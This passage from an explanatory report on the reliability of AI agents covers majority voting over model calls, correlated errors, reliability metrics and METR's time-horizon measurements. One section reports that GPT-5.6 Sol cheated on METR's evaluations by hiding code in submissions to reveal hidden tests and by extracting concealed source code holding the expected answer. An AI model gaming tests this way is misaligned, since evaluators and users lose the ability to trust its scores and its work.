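At $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps. The full puzzle has slightly more steps than that, so the chance of a perfect run is 34 percent. At $k = 4$, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99 percent. The extra vote of margin takes about a third more calls.

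| Required lead | Perfect run at 99% accuracy per call | Perfect run at 99.9% accuracy per call |
|---|---|---|
| 2 votes | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | over 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, which erred on roughly one step in a thousand. They accepted a move only when it led by three votes. The harness discarded badly formatted responses. It also discarded responses longer than 750 tokens, because those beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. In the run they report, every move was correct. They acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to find out how long a chain of model calls could be.

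Voting depends on each call covering only a few steps. At 99 percent accuracy per step, only 37 percent of responses covering 100 steps would get every step right. The wrong responses would differ in many ways, so matches would be rare. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

### Steps that a vote makes worse

Voting favours the answer the model gives most often. If the right answer comes up 40 percent of the time against a single rival, it wins the vote 23 percent of the time at $k = 3$ and under 2 percent at $k = 10$. Checkers Jumping contains steps where a wrong answer is more common than the right one, while errors in the Tower of Hanoi are spread more evenly. The million-step result therefore does not show that voting will work for other procedures.

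Pushkin and Abbé designed LEAD (lookahead-enhanced atomic decomposition) for these hard steps. The harness first requests the next move in several separate calls and accepts it if all the answers match. If they differ, it requests eight moves at a time, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It rejects any sequence that contradicts the move already made, counts each remaining sequence's answer for the disputed step as a vote, and continues until one answer leads by three votes.

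This works because a model may fail at a step when it starts there, yet get it right as part of a longer sequence. With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50 percent of the time when it started at that step. Starting one step earlier raised this to 74 percent, and two steps earlier to 100 percent.

The results for o4-mini, over 50 runs per puzzle size, show both the gain and the price:

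| Method | Solved with 11 checkers per side | Solved with 12 checkers per side | Tokens per attempt with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per call | 14% | 0% | 0.38 million |
| With a vote at each step | 76% | 16% | 1.27 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.60 million |

LEAD looks ahead only when the first answers disagree, so it misses unanimous mistakes. On puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 gave unanimous wrong answers so often that almost no run would have succeeded with the usual 17 first answers. Pushkin and Abbé raised that number to 70, and LEAD then solved 80 percent of the puzzles. Each attempt used about 44 million tokens, about 74 times as many as running one step per call. Xu and colleagues instead use one agent to check each step and another that can send the run back to an earlier step.

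### What shared errors do to a vote

The formula for voting assumes that each call errs independently of the others. A simple majority of three shows how much depends on this. Suppose each voter is wrong on 1 percent of steps, and any two wrong voters give the same answer. If their errors are independent, a wrong answer wins on

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03 percent of steps. Now suppose the three voters share a tenth of their errors. On 0.1 percent of steps all three make the same mistake, and each makes its remaining errors independently on 0.9 percent. The independent errors produce a wrong majority on about 0.02 percent of steps, which brings the total to about 0.12 percent. Over a 200-step procedure, the chance of a perfect run falls from 94 to 78 percent. More voters would reduce the 0.02 percent but leave the 0.1 percent untouched.

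In a procedure of a million steps, even very rare errors matter if every call repeats them. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of such an error, a 20-disk run would have at most about a 35 percent chance of finishing without a mistake, however large a voting lead the harness required.

Meyerson and colleagues tested for shared errors by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and found no step that was wrong both times. This is only weak evidence that the runs don't share errors, because at one error per thousand steps, each run would contain only about ten. If the runs shared a tenth of their errors, they would have one in common on average, but more than a third of the time they would have none.

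The full run contained shared errors. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, particularly when the harness repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the sample wrong answers to that step, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of these answers made the same illegal move but wrote disk 13 at different ends of the list. The harness required an exact match, so it counted them as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted them as two votes for the same wrong answer. A short program that checked whether moves were legal would have rejected both.

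### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. The idea comes from hardware, where spare parts help because parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that redundancy does not automatically give the same benefit against design faults.

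Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for the anti-missile problem that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later gave to coding agents. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, but on some inputs eight programs failed together.

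The Shape of Code compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number that independence predicts, for both the students and the agents:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs had fewer joint failures than the students', but still 7 to 71 times as many as predicted. The three observed counts are almost the same, which suggests that one or a few faults recurred in every language.

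Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and their programmers named similar parts as the most difficult. A shared specification may also cause programmers to make the same mistakes, although no published study is known to have tested this, according to The Shape of Code. In the airline example, five programmers could all misread the sentence about bag charges in the same way.

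In a conclusion quoted on Ganssle's blog, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They rejected it at the 99 percent confidence level, but only for the problem they had tested. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

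### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Two programs can fail on the same input but produce different outputs, so that neither error gains a majority. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing results on multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

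Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to give the same wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. A panel of the best models from different vendors may therefore be less independent than expected.

These percentages do not apply directly to an agent's steps. A multiple-choice question has far fewer possible wrong answers than an open calculation, which makes it easier for two wrong models to agree. Faulty answer keys could also inflate the agreement, because good models that chose the correct option would all be marked wrong. A vote's reliability also depends on how often two models err on the same question, which the study does not establish.

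### The Six Sigma Agent's 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, claims that voting can reduce errors to 3.4 per million actions, the standard in Six Sigma, a quality method from manufacturing. The system splits a task into small actions and runs each one five times on a mixture of models. It groups answers with similar meanings and takes the largest group. If that group has less than 60 percent of the votes, the system collects more answers, up to 13. The paper describes uses in invoice processing, customer support and contract analysis, and reports a 14,700-fold improvement over a single GPT-4o-mini.

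An appendix derives the error rates, including the 3.4, from the binomial formula for independent errors, starting from a 5 percent error rate per answer. The paper gives no number of trials. For 13 voters, the formula gives about 1.0 per million, not 3.4.

The rule for adding voters casts doubt on the figure even if errors are independent. If three of five answers are wrong and match, they make up 60 percent, so the system accepts them without collecting more, even though it allows up to 13 voters. By the paper's formula, at least three of five answers are wrong on 0.116 percent of actions, or about 1,160 per million.

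The reported disagreements do not fit the assumptions either. If each answer had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, two or more of five answers would be wrong on only 2.3 percent of actions, but Patel and colleagues report that about 11 percent of actions needed extra votes. Some actions may have been much harder than others, or the system may have counted equivalent answers as different.

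The paper does consider shared errors. It estimates a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.08 between models from different families and gives this upper bound on the error rate:

$$(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{independent}} + \rho\, p$$

With $\rho = 0.08$ and $p = 0.05$, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the bound is more than a thousand times the claimed rate. Patel and colleagues conclude that their system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99 with 11 voters, but their formula for the largest tolerable correlation gives one minus the correct value. With 11 voters, the error rate would exceed 3.4 per million even if errors were independent. With 13, the bound stays below that rate only if the correlation is under about 0.00005. They concede that voting cannot correct a bias all the models share.

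### Stopping when the answers differ

A system can also stop when its models or programs disagree. In one example from Patel and colleagues, the models disagreed about how serious a security report was, which prompted a person to review it. Knight and Leveson describe older systems built this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, so the aircraft had to be landed using backup procedures. On Swedish railways, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

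Suppose two voters are each wrong on 1 percent of steps and share a tenth of their errors. They will disagree on about 1.8 percent of steps and agree on a wrong answer on at most 0.11 percent. This leaves about as few undetected errors as a majority vote of three and takes one fewer call, but somebody has to deal with the disagreements.

The airline could have two models work out each refund and send the case to a clerk if the amounts differ. The 445-dollar refund would go to the clerk if the other model had calculated 370. But if both models misread the rule on bag charges in the same way, the amounts would match and the airline would pay the wrong sum.

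## Reliability as distinct from average success

Suppose two agents each settle 80 percent of an airline's refund cases correctly. Agent A gets the same 80 percent right and the rest wrong in every run. Agent B has an 80 percent chance of getting any given case right in each run. If the airline tests each case once, both agents score about 80 percent, so it can tell them apart only by running the cases repeatedly.

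Let $p_t$ be an agent's chance of succeeding at task $t$ in one run. If runs are independent, averaging over $T$ tasks gives

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right]$$

Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p_t-1)^2$ across tasks, where $p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$. The squared term equals 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task that it solves half the time.

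| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The airline can learn which cases agent A gets wrong and send them to a clerk. Agent B's errors can affect any customer, so two people with identical tickets may get different answers. Repeated attempts would leave agent A's success rate at 80 percent but would improve agent B's. A majority vote over five runs would raise agent B's rate to at least 94 percent. If a program could recognise a correct refund before payment, five attempts by agent B would almost always produce one.

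Real agents fall between the two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, its average is 50 percent, its pass^5 is 34 percent and its pass@5 is 66 percent. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites a wider gap on τ-bench, the customer-service test, where an agent could succeed in 60 percent of single runs but pass every repeated run on only 25 percent of tasks.

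### Twelve metrics from safety engineering

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In the final version of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Rabanser and colleagues explain why they could not apply this definition to agents. An agent can reach the right result by forbidden means, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will receive, and the software and users around it keep changing.

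The study instead measures consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm, which it calls safety. All four recur in the standards of safety-critical industries. Flight software has to behave the same way every time, and aircraft sensors have to work at extreme temperatures. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probability of each. Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

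| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of actions that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
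| Consistency | Resources | Falls from 1 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with altered data and tool formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score | Three measures of how well stated confidence matches success |
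| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, counting only tasks that have one |

The metrics for the mix of actions and for their order can differ sharply. Suppose a refund agent looks up the customer, looks up the booking, computes the amount and pays. In another run, it looks up the booking before the customer but otherwise does the same. The mix of actions is identical, so the first metric is 1. Two of the four positions have changed, so the order metric is 0.5, although the customer would notice no difference.

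The robustness ratios compare only average success. If an agent solves a tenth of the tasks only with the original wording and another tenth only with the new wording, its prompt robustness is still 1.

### The error in the consistency formula

The study's preprint calculated outcome consistency incorrectly, as the project's results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains. The original formula divided the variance of a task's results by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. For pass-or-fail results, this maximum is $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate.

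The researchers computed the variance in the numerator with the formula for estimating a population's variance from a sample, which made the numerator larger by a factor of $K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so the consistency was −0.25, which the code replaced with 0. A task with four successes in five therefore scored the same as one with three, and the metric in effect measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers noticed the mistake independently.

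Princeton describes the fix as a switch to the variance of the observed runs. That change alone would have made the ratio exactly 1, and the score 0, for every task with mixed results. The final version also divides by 0.25, the largest variance that any pass-or-fail task can have:

$$1 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{0.25} = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

Four successes in five now score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

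Five runs still make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true consistency of 0, but five runs can't split evenly. They all agree with probability 2/32 (score 1), split four to one with probability 10/32 (score 0.36) and split three to two with probability 20/32 (score 0.04). The expected score is

$$\tfrac{2}{32}(1) + \tfrac{10}{32}(0.36) + \tfrac{20}{32}(0.04) = 0.2$$

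For any success rate $p$, the expected score is $(2p-1)^2 + 4p(1-p)/K$. Agent B would therefore score about 0.49 on average, above its true 0.36. Computing $(KC-1)/(K-1)$ removes the bias from a measured score $C$. This correction lowers the range of outcome consistencies for the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker from 0.55–0.87 to 0.44–0.84.

### What the Princeton tests put agents through

The final study covers 15 models, up from 14 in the preprint, all made by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. People usually answer more than 90 percent of the GAIA questions correctly.

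Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so the variation came mostly from sources other than random sampling. They warn that an agent running at a higher temperature may be less consistent than their results suggest.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One version of a question about the population of Paris ended with "latest census pls". The filter that the paper describes removed only formatting debris and versions shorter than ten characters, so some rewordings may have lost information the agent needed.

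The researchers also changed the format of tool results without changing their content. They rewrote a departure time of 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM, renamed "flight_number" to "flightNumber", and nested the whole result inside an extra layer of data.

The fault test made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 percent, through problems such as timeouts and server errors. But in the published pseudocode, the harness retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. If the real code works the same way, the agent sees a fault in only about 2 percent of calls, and in about four in five runs with ten calls it sees none.

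### Findings for 15 models

Outcome consistency was modest for every model, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. On Princeton's tracker, the scores for the mix of actions range from 0.77 to 0.90, and those for order from 0.58 to 0.78. Costs also varied between runs, particularly on GAIA, where Claude and Gemini models took many more actions on hard questions.

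Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that the metric counts repeated failure as consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 16.7 percent of the time, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten other agents. Rabanser and colleagues give repeated failure as a likely reason why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

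Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and to format changes. On the tracker, eight of the 15 models have a perfect score for faults. But the agents may rarely have seen a fault, so the fault scores are weak evidence that they would cope with an unreliable tool.

Rewording caused more problems, and the effect varied between models. Most frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the few tools in τ-bench's airline tasks limit how far a misunderstanding can affect later steps, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different search. An agent that passes a rewording test in a narrow setting may therefore still fail one where it has more freedom.

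Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it is not noticeably more useful than before for telling successes from failures. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, as judged by GPT-4o from the traces. The 445-dollar refund in the airline example would count as one.

### Rewording and faults at the same time

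Rabanser and colleagues tested rewording and faults separately, but a deployed agent can encounter both in the same run. Gupta tested them together on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checked the final state of each run, so an agent could take different steps and still pass.

The agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9 percent of runs with the original wording and 88.1 percent with the heaviest rewording, which added irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. Failures rose from 5 to 19 out of 160 runs in each group. Half of the runs in each group also contained injected faults.

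Gupta also compared ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, which has the model review its failures before trying again. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that the simpler design performs better under stress, but the difference could easily be chance. The results by domain are based on even less data. For travel, Gupta reports success in 87.5 percent of single runs and a pass^2 of 75 percent, figures that a single failure in eight runs would produce. GPT-4o, the other model tested, cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was no more reliable, but both models are now old.

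### Whether reliability lags behind capability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. They found that reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1 percent would still have a high average. Most models had little room to improve on robustness, which makes up a third of the score, so large gains in the total were unlikely.

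Accuracy and reliability are closely correlated across the tracker's 15 agents (about 0.92), and the four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable. But reliability rises more slowly than accuracy. The least accurate agent has an overall reliability score of 0.69, and the most accurate, at 80.0 percent accuracy, has 0.85.

Part of this link is built into the metrics. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise reliability. The corrected outcome consistency does not have this property, because it cannot be lower than $(2a-1)^2$ for an agent with average success rate $a$. This minimum is 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy and 0.81 at 95 percent. The Brier score, the only predictability metric in the overall score, also tends to rise with accuracy once an agent succeeds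 more than half the time.

At low accuracy, the minimum instead falls as accuracy rises, from 0.44 for an agent that succeeds 16.7 percent of the time to 0 for one that succeeds half the time. As models improve from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, their consistency can therefore fall before it rises, which can make progress look slower than it would seem to a user. Pass^k avoids this problem because an agent that fails every time scores zero.

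How slow progress looks also depends on the scale. In the blog post, the researchers concede that a straight-line projection would put agents at 100 percent reliability within three years. They reject that projection because they expect going from 90 to 99 percent to be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. By that standard, reliability still lags accuracy, since the most accurate agent on the tracker has about a quarter of the least accurate agent's error rate but still half its shortfall from perfect reliability.

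The evidence comes from two benchmarks, each run with a single harness. Each of the 26 airline tasks is worth almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another harness could produce a different profile, and plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents. The study supports its conclusion for these tasks and harnesses, but can't establish how consistent an agent would be inside a system with strict tools and checks in code.

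Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would not need separate attention in a perfectly accurate agent, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent, but they consider current agents too far from perfect accuracy for this to matter. At 80 percent accuracy, agents A and B still require different precautions. In the blog post, they estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before the pattern of its errors stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They offer this as a judgement and do not derive the threshold.

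Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can give each metric a different weight or leave it out. This is reasonable for someone choosing an agent for a particular job, but it limits the value of a single ranking by overall reliability, because an airline and a novelist would weight the metrics differently.

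### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR measures capability by the length of task an agent can complete. For most tasks in its suite, which cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating its success to human time. In its simplest form the curve is

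$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon, $H_{50}$, is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success four times in five. Neither is the length of time for which an agent can work unattended, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

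In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth as long. These values are approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations the following month that affected its measurements. If the agent had a constant error rate per unit of human time, as in the formula for compounding errors, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent one, or 4 hours 40 minutes.

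A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model, as GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours suggest. A model with an 80 percent horizon of one hour may therefore always succeed at some one-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than succeeding four times in five at each.

METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For Claude Opus 4.6, extending the curve to 99 percent would give a horizon of about nine seconds, whereas assuming a constant error rate would give about 13 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and they differ so much that one can infer very little from a 50 percent horizon about performance at the reliability a critical task requires.

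Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve in place of METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks barely became harder for the systems. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

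Estimates are less reliable for long tasks. When METR released version 1.1 of its test suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or longer but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

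### How cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended mainly on how METR scored cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness.

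| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The interval is very wide because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

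Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to delegate work, since a copied answer doesn't do the job. But it may understate what the model could do if cheating were impossible, because an agent that takes a shortcut doesn't show whether it could have solved the task without one. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in its tests may not carry over to another harness.

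METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. The models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

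In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that data from inside AI companies give a less favourable picture than METR's charts. The length of real tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. These data come from one company over a few months, and real work differs from METR's tasks in more than difficulty. METR had earlier found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

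## Where errors enter a run and how they spread

A success rate shows how often an agent fails, but not what went wrong. An agent that refunds 205 dollars instead of 370 may have misread the booking, miscalculated the total or opened the wrong customer's record, and each fault needs a different remedy. To find out which occurred, someone has to read the trace step by step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs this way.

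### How people and models labelled the mistakes

The largest group, 1,851 runs, came from Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use. Another 565 came from SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, and 102 from BixBench, where they analyse biological data. Terminal-Bench runs averaged 33 steps, SWE-bench runs 28 and BixBench runs 10, and the longest run had 200. The software and computer-use agents ran on models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

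A step counted as a mistake if it met three conditions. The agent had to make a decision that changed the state of the task, so reading a file did not count. The decision had to be wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. It also had to lead the task away from any path that could still solve it. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. For software and computer use, the team also checked existing datasets' labels for every step.

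A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in software and computer use into 78 types in ten families. It didn't decide which steps were wrong. A second model agreed with it reasonably well on the family (0.66) but poorly on the exact type (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues base their conclusions on the families.

### Root faults and cascades

The sorting model also labelled each mistake as a root fault, which is a fresh error, or a cascade, which follows from an earlier mistake.

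Suppose the refund agent records one passenger instead of two and calculates a refund of 205 dollars. The payment tool checks the booking and rejects the amount, and the agent sends the same call three more times. The trace contains one misreading and four rejected calls. Someone who only counted mistakes would conclude that the agent has trouble with the payment tool, although the tool worked properly and the original error was the passenger count.

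| Family of mistakes | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Action (such as invalid commands and repeated calls) | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment (such as assuming a missing program is installed) | 6.9% | 75% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% |

Action mistakes are the most common type, at 45 percent of all mistakes, but about two-thirds of them cascade from earlier ones. They make up only 24 percent of first mistakes, compared with 46 percent for reasoning and planning mistakes together, which are 35 percent of all mistakes.

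However, action errors are so numerous that they still include more root faults than any other family. Multiplying the two columns shows that action root faults make up about 16 percent of all mistakes, planning root faults 11 percent and reasoning root faults 7 percent. An engineer who dismissed invalid commands as symptoms would miss many original errors.

Root faults make up 58 percent of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39 percent in the last third. Faults involving tools and the environment, such as a missing installation, fall from 14 percent of mistakes to about 3 percent. Late in a run, agents start to make mistakes in finishing the task, such as declaring it done too early or checking it badly.

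### How much likelier an error becomes after an error

The formula for compounding errors assumes that a mistake at one step leaves the odds at the next unchanged. The step labels contradict this:

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a mistake after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

The two figures in each column differ because mistakes come in clusters. If steps were independent, the figures would be about equal. If each step's outcome depends only on the one before, a cluster lasts $1/(1-b)$ steps on average, where $b$ is the chance of a mistake after a wrong step. That average is 1.7 steps in software and 2.4 in computer use.

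At a given average error rate, more runs have no errors when errors cluster, because the errors fall in fewer runs. In computer use, about 11 percent of steps are wrong, and the average run is about 31 steps long. If errors were independent, only 3 percent of 31-step runs would have no errors. With a 5.3 percent chance of an error after each correct step, 18 percent would have none.

In fact, 1,022 of the 1,851 computer-use runs, or 55 percent, have no step labelled wrong. Differences in run length explain some of this gap. Another likely reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, so agents make no mistakes on many of them and a lot on others.

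Such differences also inflate the apparent effect of one mistake on the next. Suppose half the runs are on easy tasks and contain no mistakes, while the other half are on hard tasks where each step has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong. Across all the runs, a mistake would follow a wrong step 20 percent of the time and a correct step only 9 percent of the time, even though no mistake caused another. The jump from 5.3 to 58.1 percent therefore does not measure how much one mistake raises the chance of another.

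Wang and colleagues raise the same concern and cite evidence that controls better for difficulty. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into a model's history, and its later accuracy fell. Another study that Wang and colleagues cite held the model and the task fixed, and found that a tool call that departed from the usual route made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. Mistakes seem to cause more mistakes, but the effect is probably smaller than the pooled figures suggest.

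Wang and colleagues also replace the premise that nothing corrects an error. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. The table gives the chance of each state after one more step:

| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $1-q$ | $q$ | 0 |
| Contaminated | $r$ | $1-r-b$ | $b$ |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here $q$ is the chance that an error enters a clean run, $r$ the chance that the agent repairs it, and $b$ the chance that the error becomes irreversible. With $q = 0.03$, $b = 0.05$ and no repair, about 11 percent of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If the agent repairs a quarter of contaminated states at each step, the figure rises to about 60 percent. Halving $q$ instead, with no repair, would raise it only from 11 to about 31 percent. These values are illustrative, but they show why the recovery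 rate matters so much in a long run.

### Recovery after the first mistake

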